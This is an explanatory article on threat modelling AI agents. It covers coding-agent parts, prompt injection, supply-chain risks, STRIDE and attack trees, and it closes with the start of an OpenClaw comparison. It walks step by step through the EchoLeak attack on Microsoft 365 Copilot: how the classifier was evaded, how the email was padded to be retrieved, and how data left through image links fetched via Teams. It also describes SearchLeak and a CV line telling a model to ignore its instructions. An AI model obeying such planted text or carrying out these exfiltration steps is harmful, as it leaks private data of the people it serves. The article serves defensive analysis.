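# Threat modelling of AI agents across SDKs, plugins and supply chains

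## What an agent is built from and what a threat model is

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could attack a system, and what to do about it, before anyone tries. Microsoft and others developed much of its current form around the end of the 1990s, for programs that did only what their code specified. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The older methods fit agents poorly because an agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it has just read, and because its parts come from people who have never met.

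An attacker needs only one of those parts to have an entry point, which is a place where an attacker can first put text, code or settings into the system. An attack path is the sequence of steps from an entry point to a harm.

### The parts of one coding agent

This example uses real software but a fictional company, which sells concert tickets online. It also publishes a small open-source package that theatres use to check tickets at the door, so anyone can read the package's repository and open an issue there. The company's developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a terminal on their laptops. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The result of each step goes back to the model, which picks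 the next step.

The model runs on the provider's computers, and the agent requests it by a name, which can be an alias. The experiments in *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) requested "claude-haiku-4-5", which the provider resolved to a version dated 1 October 2025. Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds the same seven subsystems in all of them, including the loop, the tools, the safety controls and the extensions. The harnesses range from about 100 lines of code to about a million.

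A software development kit (SDK) is library code that developers use to build an agent or connect it to tools. Anthropic's Agent SDK puts Claude Code's loop inside other applications, and its TypeScript and Python versions both bundle a compiled copy of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. If the ticket company imports this SDK into its customer-service application, the application will also contain the whole coding agent.

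The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools or data to an agent; the ticket company has one for its issue tracker and one for its bookings database. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual layout as a main file called SKILL.md, with optional scripts and reference documents beside it. The model loads a skill by itself when its description seems to fit the task. Barbaste and colleagues found skills in nine of their eleven agents and MCP in eight.

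A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, commands or settings to an agent, and it can include skills and MCP servers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also lists executables, background monitors and hooks among the things a plugin can contain. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. Developers find plugins in catalogues called marketplaces. In *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, Anthropic invites anyone to host a marketplace, which requires only a git repository with one correctly formatted file.

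Instruction files are text files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that an agent reads from disk and follows. Developers use them for build commands and house rules. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the model decides when to call an outside tool, whereas the harness loads the instruction file every time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from the folder where the developer starts it and from every folder above, and loads those in subfolders once the agent accesses a file there.

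The harness, the MCP servers and the ticket company's own code all depend on third-party packages, often hundreds of them. The same laptop also holds credentials: the key for the model, a GitHub token, a database password and the token that publishes the ticket-checking package. The ticket company ships its software through a CI pipeline, a set of automatic jobs that test, build and publish software when a repository changes. Anthropic, which ships the agent, has one too, and so very likely do the developers of most of the plugins and packages. In security, a system's supply chain is everything it takes from others, including pipelines.

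| Part | Who writes it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider | The provider, also by moving an alias to a newer version |
| SDK and harness | The vendor's engineers | Anyone who can publish a release |
| Built-in tools | The vendor's engineers | The vendor; the user's settings decide which run unasked |
| MCP server | A service company, a volunteer or the team | Its author, and for a remote server without any new installation |
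| Plugin | Anyone | Its author, or whoever takes over the author's repository |
| Skill | A plugin author, a teammate or the agent itself | Anyone, or any program, with write access to the folder |
| Instruction file | The team | Anyone whose change the team merges; any program that can write to the disk |
| Packages | Mostly outside maintainers | Whoever holds the publishing credentials |
| Credentials | The service that issues them | The issuer can revoke them; any program that can read them can copy them |
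| CI pipeline | The team, in files in the repository | Anyone who can change those files, and the authors of any outside steps they call |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for security, and few developers could fill it in for their own laptop. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones, so a plugin may change after a developer has read it. Pinning prevents this by fixing a dependency or plugin to one exact reviewed version. Developers also can't assume that someone upstream has checked the code. Anthropic reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not security-audit any MCP server. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) describes the plugin marketplace as having no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox at run time, while an installed plugin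 gets access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. Anthropic acknowledged this access in April 2026, when its *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* called plugins "highly trusted components" that can run arbitrary code with the user's privileges.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Even a system that is barely an agent can be exposed, such as a language model that sorts job applications for a firm. An applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The Record explained that the system could then treat the line as a command rather than as part of the document.

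The cause is that a language model receives the developer's request, the harness's standing instructions, the contents of a file and the output of a command as text in one context, and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a specialist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that a model handles.

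SQL injection is a similar problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database doesn't run the data as a command. Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can partly make up for this by marking the trusted part with special control tokens, a method that Google's *Focus on Agents* mentions, or by training the model to give some sources priority.

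*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same fault as an inverted order of trust. An agent should give the most trust to the developer who built it, then to the operator who deployed it, then to the user, and the least to the environment, which includes web pages, files and tool output. In practice, most agents treat tool output as authoritative, and the harness usually passes it back to the model without marking its source.

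A chatbot that falls for planted text gives a bad answer, but a coding agent can run any command its user could run, so text it reads can act as code. Suppose a stranger opens an issue in the ticket company's public repository. The issue reports a real bug and asks whoever fixes it to run a "diagnostic" script first. The stranger has no right to run anything on the developer's laptop, but the agent works there with the developer's account and permissions. If it takes the request as part of its job, it runs the script. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported a similar case that July, in which hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps, a service for managing code and projects, could make coding agents access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

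In security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less. Developers can correct this flaw in an ordinary program, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood of confusion and the damage it can do instead of waiting for a fix. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

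Vendors put checks between the model and the shell. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves file edits and most commands. In its automatic mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Both checks catch some harmful actions, but a developer who approves forty commands a day stops reading them, and the reviewing model is also a language model and can misjudge actions. Anthropic says on its security page that no system is completely immune. It is therefore sensible for a threat modeller to assume that some injection will succeed and to focus on what the agent could do next.

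Models are meant to follow instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, so an attacker who can write to one avoids the hard part of the attack, which is tricking the model into following malicious instructions.

### Dependencies fixed before release and dependencies picked up while running

Developers of conventional software settle its dependencies before release. They list the libraries, a tool works out the exact versions, and a scanner or a person can check them before any customer runs the program. An agent has such dependencies too, but it also acquires others while it works. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), a survey of attacks on agentic supply chains, illustrates these with a travel agent.

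A company asks its agent to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. The agent searches the web for "Berlin conference hotels" and finds a blog post claiming that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside booking interface. The agent reasons that a discount would serve the goal, so it downloads the Python library that the post suggests and runs it. Nobody at the company had heard of the blog or the library when they deployed the agent, so no scan before release could have covered either one. The attacker only needed to publish a blog post and a package, without breaking into the model or the company's servers.

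The survey compares build-time and run-time supply chains. Build-time dependencies are libraries and compiled programs, which developers resolve before deployment and attackers exploit through flaws in the code. Run-time dependencies also include documents, data and tools, which the agent selects by their apparent meaning and attackers exploit through wording. These dependencies can also form loops, because an agent may write to a shared wiki that another agent later reads.

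Common package managers let a package run code during installation, so a malicious package can do harm before the agent calls the library. Language models also sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. The invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can guess them, register them and wait for an agent to install the packages.

The division between build-time and run-time dependencies is less clean than the survey's table suggests. The table gives the source of build-time dependencies as a "verified vendor", which is too generous a description of public package registries. Much of a coding agent's equipment also falls between the two categories. The ticket company chose its MCP servers and plugins in advance, but their contents can change afterwards. Yang and colleagues are right that nobody can list every run-time dependency beforehand. But a threat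 modeller can list the channels through which they arrive, such as web search, package installation, the issue tracker and each MCP server, and build the threat model around those.

### The four questions

Practitioners usually organise a threat model around four questions: What are we building? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did we do well enough? Adam Shostack, formerly of Microsoft, did much to popularise them.

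For the ticket company, the answer to the first question is a diagram of the agent and its surroundings, based on the table above. The second answer is a list of threats, each specific enough for someone to disagree with, such as "a stranger's issue text can lead the agent to run a script that reads the publishing token" rather than just "prompt injection". The third is a response to each threat. The team may remove the feature, add a control, or accept the risk in writing, and somebody has to own each decision. Teams tend to skip the fourth question, which calls for a test. The team can plant a harmless instruction in an issue, run the agent, and see whether a dummy token leaves the laptop. An exposure is any attack path, or step of one, that the present controls leave open.

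Threat modellers answer these questions mostly with three older techniques, alongside newer catalogues for AI systems such as MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO.

#### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Systems engineers devised data flow diagrams in the 1970s to show how data moves through a program, and threat modellers added trust boundaries to them in the early 2000s. A diagram contains outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. A trust boundary is a line where data or code passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Part of the ticket company's diagram, with a double bar for each boundary, looks like this:

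- stranger → issue tracker ‖ agent → shell → project files and tokens
- package registry ‖ shell → project files and tokens

In the first line, the issue tracker deserves attention because it stores developers' notes together with strangers' text, and the agent receives both through a single flow. In the second, a package can reach the same tokens without involving the model.

#### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. The analyst asks whether each of the six could happen at a given element or flow in the diagram.

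| Category | Property at stake | Example at the ticket company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An attacker offers an MCP server under the name of a well-known payment service |
| Tampering | Integrity | A pull request slips an extra line into CLAUDE.md |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The agent commits under the developer's name, and the log cannot show which of them did it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent copies a database password into a public issue comment |
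| Denial of service | Availability | A planted file keeps the agent looping until it has spent the month's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger who may only open issues gets a command to run with a developer's rights |

The list is quick to learn and a useful reminder, but an analyst who works through it item by item can miss an attack made of several steps that each look harmless.

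#### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the other end, with the attacker's goal. Bruce Schneier made the method widely known in the late 1990s, after earlier work on "threat trees" at Bell Laboratories. The goal stands at the root. Below it the analyst writes the conditions that would achieve it, then the conditions for those, and notes at each fork whether the attacker needs all of them or only one. Here the goal is to publish a malicious version of the package that theatres install:

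- Publish a malicious version (any one of these)
  - Persuade a maintainer to merge malicious code
  - Steal the publishing token from a laptop (all of these)
    - Get the agent to run a command (any one of these)
      - Plant text in a public issue
      - Add a line to CLAUDE.md
      - Push an update to a plugin
    - Have the command read the token
    - Send the token out over the network

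Each route from a bottom entry to the root, together with whatever else the forks require, is an attack path. Three of the four paths here need the command to read the token. That makes reading the token a choke point, which is a step shared by many attack paths, where one fix breaks them all. The company could take the token off the laptops and let only the CI pipeline publish, which would break all three paths regardless of what the agent had been reading. The analyst would then have to add a new branch to the tree, because the pipeline would hold a token worth stealing.

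## Tracing one attack path by hand through Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Security, a start-up that researches attacks on AI systems, published a complete attack path through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its researchers could send one email to an employee of a company that used Copilot and receive the company's internal data on their own server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. The path is useful to trace by hand because Microsoft had placed several defences along it, each reasonable on its own.

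### From an email to a leak

Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats that the employee can read, and passes the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. Only employees can query Copilot, and it could not send email on its own, so an outsider seemed to have no way to give it instructions or get data out of it.

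Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch prompt injections before the model received them. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how they got past it. They worded the email as a request to its recipient and never mentioned an assistant or AI. Many legitimate business emails ask the reader to gather information, so the classifier had little basis for flagging this one.

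The email then had to appear in Copilot's search results. This kind of search typically represents each passage as a point in a space where passages with similar meanings are close together, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. A short email occupies one point, and few questions are close to it, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on everyday office subjects such as onboarding and leave of absence. They repeated their instructions in every section. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, but questions on various subjects did retrieve the email.

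This "zero-click" attack may still require the victim to use Copilot. In Ravia's account, the email reaches the model when a user's question retrieves it, so an employee who never used Copilot was safe. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, likewise assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot something. However, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot reads emails in the background.

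Once the outside email and the company's internal material were in the same context, the model followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive item there. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model act on trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the model used an employee's read access to carry out an outsider's instruction.

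The model could only write an answer, so the researchers had it write the secret into a web address on their own server. A server logs the addresses that browsers request, so one request would deliver the secret. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.

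The researchers removed the need for a click by having the model write an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. The image got through the same gap in the filter, but the page's content security policy blocked it. This policy lists the sites from which the page may load images, and the researchers' server was not on it. The list did include SharePoint and Teams, and each had a service that would fetch an outside address on request. The SharePoint route required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams route required no action from the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the secret arrived as part of the address.

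The researchers also added a line asking the recipient not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot then left the email out of its references, so the employee had no obvious way to trace a strange answer back to the email. The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had just fetched, but not files it had not fetched.

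Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and none needed to do anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, contains two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 and marked its scope as "changed", which means a weakness in one component causes harm in an area under another's authority. The US national database gave it 7.5 and marked the scope as unchanged. The two scorers also differed on a minor effect on integrity, but their main disagreement was over whether the attack crossed a boundary.

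In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) described its defences against injected text as either probabilistic, making an attack less likely to succeed, or deterministic, guaranteeing that a particular attack fails. It also says that it designs systems so that an injection can succeed without harming customers, by restricting permissions, blocking known ways of getting data out and asking for the user's consent. EchoLeak shows a limit of this scheme. The classifier was probabilistic, so it could be expected to miss some emails. But the researchers also got past the link filter and the content security policy, which were fixed rules that blocked only what their designers had anticipated.

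### A review that passes every part

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's guide, describes a hypothetical ordinary STRIDE review of an assistant like Copilot. The reviewer checks each component separately for the six kinds of threat and finds no problems. The table compares that review with EchoLeak, and its last row extends Schneider's example to the browser.

| Component | Why the reviewer passes it | What happened there in EchoLeak |
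|---|---|---|
| Email intake | Access to the mailbox requires a login, and standard checks partly confirm the sender | A stranger sent an email, as strangers may |
| Retrieval | The system filters documents and does not trust them directly | An outside email and internal files entered one context |
| Model | Only authorised staff can change the model or its standing instructions | The model followed the email and selected a secret |
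| Tool connectors | Each tool is on an approved list and checks permissions | Copilot read only what the employee could read |
| Browser | The page loads images only from approved sites | The browser contacted Teams, an approved site |

Nobody in this attack forged an identity, broke a login or altered a program. Schneider argues that component reviews miss such attacks because the reviewer assesses each threat separately, while the attacker connects them. Here, the text that enters through the mailbox can do harm only because the model later reads it and the browser then acts on the model's answer.

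A defender of STRIDE would say that the reviewer applied it to the wrong thing, and Schneider agrees. Applying the same six categories to the whole path, from an outside sender to an outside server, quickly reveals the attack. It involves information disclosure, because internal data reaches an outsider, and elevation of privilege, because someone who may only send email can use an employee's read access.

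Schneider's hypothetical reviewer is also rather lenient. The reviewer passes the retrieval component because the system supposedly does not directly trust retrieved text, but nobody can promise that of a language model. A stricter reviewer would have failed the component and probably listed "prompt injection" in the report. The team would then have responded with a classifier, which Microsoft already had. The reviewer would need to trace the rest of the path to discover that an attack the classifier misses can send data out through Teams.

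Large companies make this harder by giving each component to a different team. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the very high side for a full fix. He said the delay was partly due to the time it took to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May.

### Schneider's scenario method

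Schneider instead proposes following hostile text through the system and writing down what happens. His method has eight steps in three phases: discovering paths, setting them out formally, and trying to break the proposed defences. He uses it alongside STRIDE and other threat lists, and doesn't offer a new catalogue of his own.

Suppose the ticket company from the previous section builds a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings in the customer database through an MCP server, and sends replies. The analyst first sorts the parts of the system into five zones and marks the trust boundaries between them.

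| Zone | What belongs in it | At the ticket company |
|---|---|---|
| Input surfaces | Everything that enters the model's context | Customers' emails, database records, tool descriptions |
| Planning and reasoning | Interpreting the goal and choosing tools | Deciding which bookings to look up |
| Tool execution | Calls to outside capabilities | Database queries and outgoing email |
| Memory and state | The conversation, interim results and anything saved for later | Notes on earlier complaints |
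| Communication between agents | Messages that agents exchange | Empty, as there is only one agent |

A zone marks a place to look and doesn't indicate whether anything there is safe. EchoLeak entered through the input surfaces, changed the model's task, and left when the browser acted on the answer. Schneider's five zones cover the agent's own loop, so an analyst who fills them in mechanically could leave out the browser, which also belongs on the diagram.

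Next the analyst lists every entry point in each zone. Incoming emails are obvious. Database records are easier to overlook because they sit inside the company, but they contain names and special requests that customers type into the booking form. A stranger could plant an instruction there months before the agent reads it. The text that the MCP server returns and the updates to its code are two more entry points.

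For each entry point, the analyst then walks through a scenario, asking at every step what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that defence failed. Schneider advises teams not to propose solutions until they understand the whole path. He also suggests writing the attacker's aim in the format product teams use for features, for example, "As a stranger who writes to support, I want the agent to send me other customers' bookings, so that I can sell their details." An aim that names a person and an impact gives the team a more specific goal to put at the top of an attack tree than "attacker compromises the agent".

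The riskiest scenarios go into an attack tree. Schneider tags each step with a risk from a list published by the security non-profit OWASP, and looks up the matching audit requirements. The tree for the support agent has two paths, with invented probabilities:

- Customers' records reach an attacker (any one of these)
  - Path A, a planted email (all of these)
    - The mail filter misses it: 0.5
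    - The model follows it and looks up other customers' records: 0.8
    - The agent emails the records to the attacker: 0.5
  - Path B, a malicious update to the MCP server (all of these)
    - The company installs the update: 0.02
    - The server can read the database: 1
    - The server sends the records out over the network: 0.9

In Path A, the attacker writes as a customer, so the agent's ordinary reply carries the data out. The 0.5 for that step allows for a check on outgoing mail. In Path B, the second figure is 1 because the server is meant to read the database.

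### The arithmetic of the tree

If every step in an attack must succeed, the attack's probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the planted email and 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the malicious update.

When either path would do, the analyst works out the chance that both fail and subtracts it from 1:

P(either path) = 1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.018) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.214

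Adding the two paths' probabilities would give 0.218, which double-counts the cases where both succeed. With more paths, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) for every path.

The figures for Path A are per planted email, and those for Path B are per year of updates. The total of 0.214 is therefore the chance of a leak in a year when the company receives one such email.

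The company can now compare two controls. It could bar the agent from sending mail outside the company and have an employee send the agent's drafts instead. Or it could pin the MCP server to a reviewed version, which might cut the chance of installing a malicious update from 0.02 to 0.005.

| Control | Path A | Path B | Either path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.214 |
| Bar outside mail | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
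| Pin the MCP server | 0.20 | 0.0045 | 0.204 |
| Both | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

Barring outside mail removes more than nine-tenths of the total risk. Pinning cuts the likelihood of Path B to a quarter but removes only about a twentieth of the total risk, because it does not affect Path A. Once the company has barred outside mail, pinning is well worth doing because only Path B remains.

Pinning does not eliminate the risk at its step, because a reviewer can approve a malicious version by mistake. Schneider also warns about a weaker form of pinning that checks only whether a tool's description has changed. A server can change what its code does while keeping the same description.

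The probabilities are guesses, but the ranking does not depend on their exact values. If the mail filter missed only one planted email in ten, the probability of Path A would fall to 0.04, still more than twice that of Path B. The filter would have to stop over 95 per cent of planted emails before the malicious update became the more likely route. The most useful result of these calculations is how far the estimates can shift before the ranking changes. The estimates are too rough to justify reporting three decimal places to the board.

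### The same path as a graph

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (March 2026), in *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, draw attack paths as a causal threat graph. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and an arrow connects it to whatever it can influence. The analyst labels every arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and marks the arrows that a defence could cut. The support agent's two paths look like this:

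- customer's email → model → database lookup → outgoing email
- server update → MCP server → database records → network

Much of the information is in the labels. The analyst would label the arrow from the email to the model with a technique, "injected text", and a condition, "the filter misses it".

This graph starts from what the attacker controls and works forwards, unlike a tree. Analysts can use either to record what they found by walking through Schneider's zones. The tree is better at showing which steps an attacker needs together, since only the labels show this in the graph. Choke points are easier to see in the graph, because a step that six paths share appears once with six arrows leading into it, whereas a tree may repeat it in six branches. Programs that search for paths automatically also need something like a graph.

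Dehghantanha and Homayoun's graph has no loops, which makes agents with memory awkward to model. If the support agent saves a planted instruction in its notes and reads it again the following week, the analyst has to draw the agent twice. Schneider's separate zone for memory makes this case harder to overlook.

According to the paper, five typical paths cover most observed attacks. They include a direct prompt that leads to tool misuse, planted content that does the same, and poisoned documents that a later query retrieves. EchoLeak is closest to the poisoned-document path. The email stayed in the searchable material until a question retrieved it, and the model then caused the damage by writing an answer, without calling a tool to send anything.

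The paper also proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance, which is the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. In symbols, where U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

Distance counts the arrows on a path, and a larger distance is supposed to mean more barriers. The count gives a filter that misses half of all attacks the same weight as one that misses hardly any. For the support agent, a customer's email is two arrows from a database lookup and a server update is two arrows from the database records, although Path A is eleven times as likely as Path B.

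The definition permits other weights for the arrows, and a standard choice is −ln p, where p is the arrow's probability. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most likely one. Path A then has a total weight of about 1.6 and Path B about 4.0. This method brings the probabilities back into the graph, so its results are subject to the same doubts as the probabilities.

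### An attacker who adapts

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In practice a team estimates each defence separately and multiplies the results, which treats the steps as independent. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of planted emails. If their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent get past both. If both filters learned from similar examples and miss the same emails, 10 per cent get past both, and the second filter adds no protection.

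If the company trusts its three separate figures for Path A but doesn't know how the steps are related, the path's true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if the emails that the filter misses are the same ones that manipulate the model and pass the outgoing check. The relation between the two paths matters much less, because if their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.018, the probability that at least one succeeds must lie between 0.20 and 0.218.

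An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem, because the separate figures change too. A filter that misses half of the attacks in a test set has a miss rate of 0.5 only for that set. An attacker can get a similar filter, try different wordings on it and send only one that passes. The filter's miss rate is then close to 1, and Path A rises to 0.4. If the attacker also rehearses against the same model, Path A rises to 0.5. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which amounts to setting the model's figure to 1 from the start.

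The researchers who found EchoLeak worked this way, spending about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Blocked steps delayed them but didn't end the attack. When the filter removed ordinary links, they looked for another notation. When the content security policy blocked their server, they went through the list of approved sites until they found one that would fetch a URL for them.

Attackers can also try again. If each planted email had an independent 0.20 chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Real attempts are not independent, since ten copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker would send ten different ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore recommend testing each case several times and counting the attack as successful if any run succeeds. In a public contest Microsoft held to break such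 defences, more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts.

Defences have improved a good deal since EchoLeak. In July 2026 Microsoft began filtering email for text aimed at AI assistants, with the filter on by default for customers on its higher security plans (Microsoft, 2026). In August, Anthropic published an outside evaluation of Claude Code's automatic mode, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. The programmer Simon Willison reports the result in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection from his weblog, and wants more independent confirmation.

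He describes an attack that he doubts the mode could stop. A malicious package's documentation tells developers to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals their data. The instruction looks like any other set-up step. If Anthropic's result holds up, the 0.8 in Path A is far too high for a current model, and a sensible attacker will put more effort into Path B.

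### Asking what happens when a control fails

Schneider's last phase addresses some of this through reasoning rather than calculation. For each proposed control, the team asks what happens if someone bypasses it, misconfigures it or knows about it and adapts. He recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step. A mail classifier and the model's own training may not be independent, because one cleverly worded email may defeat both. Pairing the classifier with a limit on database queries is better, since the email's wording can't change the limit.

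In the support agent's table, Path A drops to zero once an employee sends the replies, but this assumes the employee reads the drafts first. In a similar test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid participants were approving an agent's actions when the researchers swapped in a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, according to figures that Willison quotes, while the automatic mode would have blocked 89 per cent of such commands. If support staff were equally inattentive, the company would be relying on someone who approves nearly everything to check outgoing replies. It would do better to have the mail system block replies that contain another customer's booking number.

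If the agent could look up only the bookings of the customer who wrote in, the attacker would learn nothing new even if the planted email succeeded completely. The MCP server would have to enforce this limit itself, using the sender's address and the company's own login system. A line in the agent's instructions would leave the decision with the model, which the attacker has taken over.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

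*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker check that needs no probabilities. It names three properties that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Schneider applies this test to every kind of session a system runs. If a session has all three properties, he treats it as vulnerable to data theft, regardless of the tree's estimates for individual steps, and redesigns it to remove one.

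Copilot had all three in a session that looked like an employee asking a question, and the support agent has them too. Filters do not change the outcome of the test. Willison considers a product that stops 95 per cent of attacks a failure, because an attacker will look for the remaining 5 per cent. MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident. A developer may add one server that reads private files and another that reads public web pages, and neither server's author knows about the other server.

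Willison usually recommends removing the route by which data can leave, because an assistant without private data or outside text is not much use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by using fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. It is not designed to keep injected text away from the model.

It is hard to find every route by which data can leave Copilot. A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a new attack, which began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot treated text inside the link as a prompt, searched the employee's mail and added an image to its answer, with what it had found in the image's address. The browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing, before Copilot had made it harmless. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image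 search fetches outside addresses. The data therefore left Copilot the same way as in EchoLeak, but through Bing instead of Teams.

Microsoft has fixed this path too, but closing one service at a time leaves others that attackers could find. Varonis advises companies to check every approved site for services that fetch a user-supplied address. This would target the last step of the path, which is its choke point.

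Salesforce had a related vulnerability in 2025. Its policy still allowed a web domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers bought the domain and received customers' data there. Microsoft also lists a subtler way to leak data. If an outsider can observe whether an agent has called a certain tool, an injected instruction can leak one bit at a time by making the agent either call the tool or not.

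The test covers little besides data theft. An agent can do harm without sending data out, for example by deleting bookings or refunding the wrong person. The test also covers only what the model can reach in a session, and Path B hardly involves the model. Even if the company limits lookups and bars outside mail, the MCP server still has a login for the whole customer database and runs on a machine with a network connection. To close Path B, the company has to restrict where the server may send data.

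## Three threat models of one agent, OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They extend it with skills from ClawHub, the project's own marketplace. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills, reports that OpenClaw has more than 141,000 GitHub stars and that some users connect it to their workplace chat and financial accounts.

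Three analyses of OpenClaw appeared in February 2026. The project added its own threat model to its repository on 8 February, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published an investigation the next day. On 20 February the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an article by Ken Huang, who runs the firm DistributedApps.ai. OpenClaw was changing rapidly, so the three analyses may describe slightly different versions of it, but their main differences come from their methods.

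One attack path is enough to compare the three threat models. A stranger publishes a skill on ClawHub, somebody installs it, and the skill steals the credentials on that person's computer. Attackers were already using this path. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, in early February Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17 per cent of the skills it had analysed, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills.

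### The project's own threat model

The project built its threat model on a data flow diagram and on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker gets it). Each tactic and technique has a number, so teams can check that they mean the same one.

The early version of OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) defines five trust boundaries. The last column of the table below shows what happens as a skill from ClawHub passes each one.

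| Trust boundary | Controls there | Effect on a skill from ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Pairing codes, lists of allowed senders, logins | None, because the user installs the skill |
| Session isolation | A separate session for each agent, channel and sender | None, because the skill works inside the session |
| Tool execution | A Docker container, or the user's approval for commands that run directly on the computer | Applies when the skill has the agent run a command |
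| External content | Tags around fetched pages and emails, with a warning to the language model | Applies to pages the skill has the agent fetch |
| Supply chain | ClawHub's publishing rules and moderation | The main check |

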